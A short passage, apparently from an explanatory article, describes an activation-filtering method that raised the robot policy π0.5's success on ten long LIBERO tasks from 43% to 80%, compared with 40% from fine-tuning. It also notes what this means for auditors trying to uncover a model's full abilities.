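A direction with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 keeps 82% of its strength, while one with s = f = 0.9 keeps 10%. Another setting blends the filtered activations with the originals.

On ten long LIBERO tasks, this raised π0.5's success rate from 43% to 80%. Fine-tuning on the same 15 runs per task gave 40%, which Miao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They used an early checkpoint that still failed often, so a fully trained model would have less to gain. An auditor who relied on fine-tuning would have missed the additional ability. The filter can make a rare behaviour common, but it needs at least one successful run to start from, so it can't uncover a behaviour that has never appeared.
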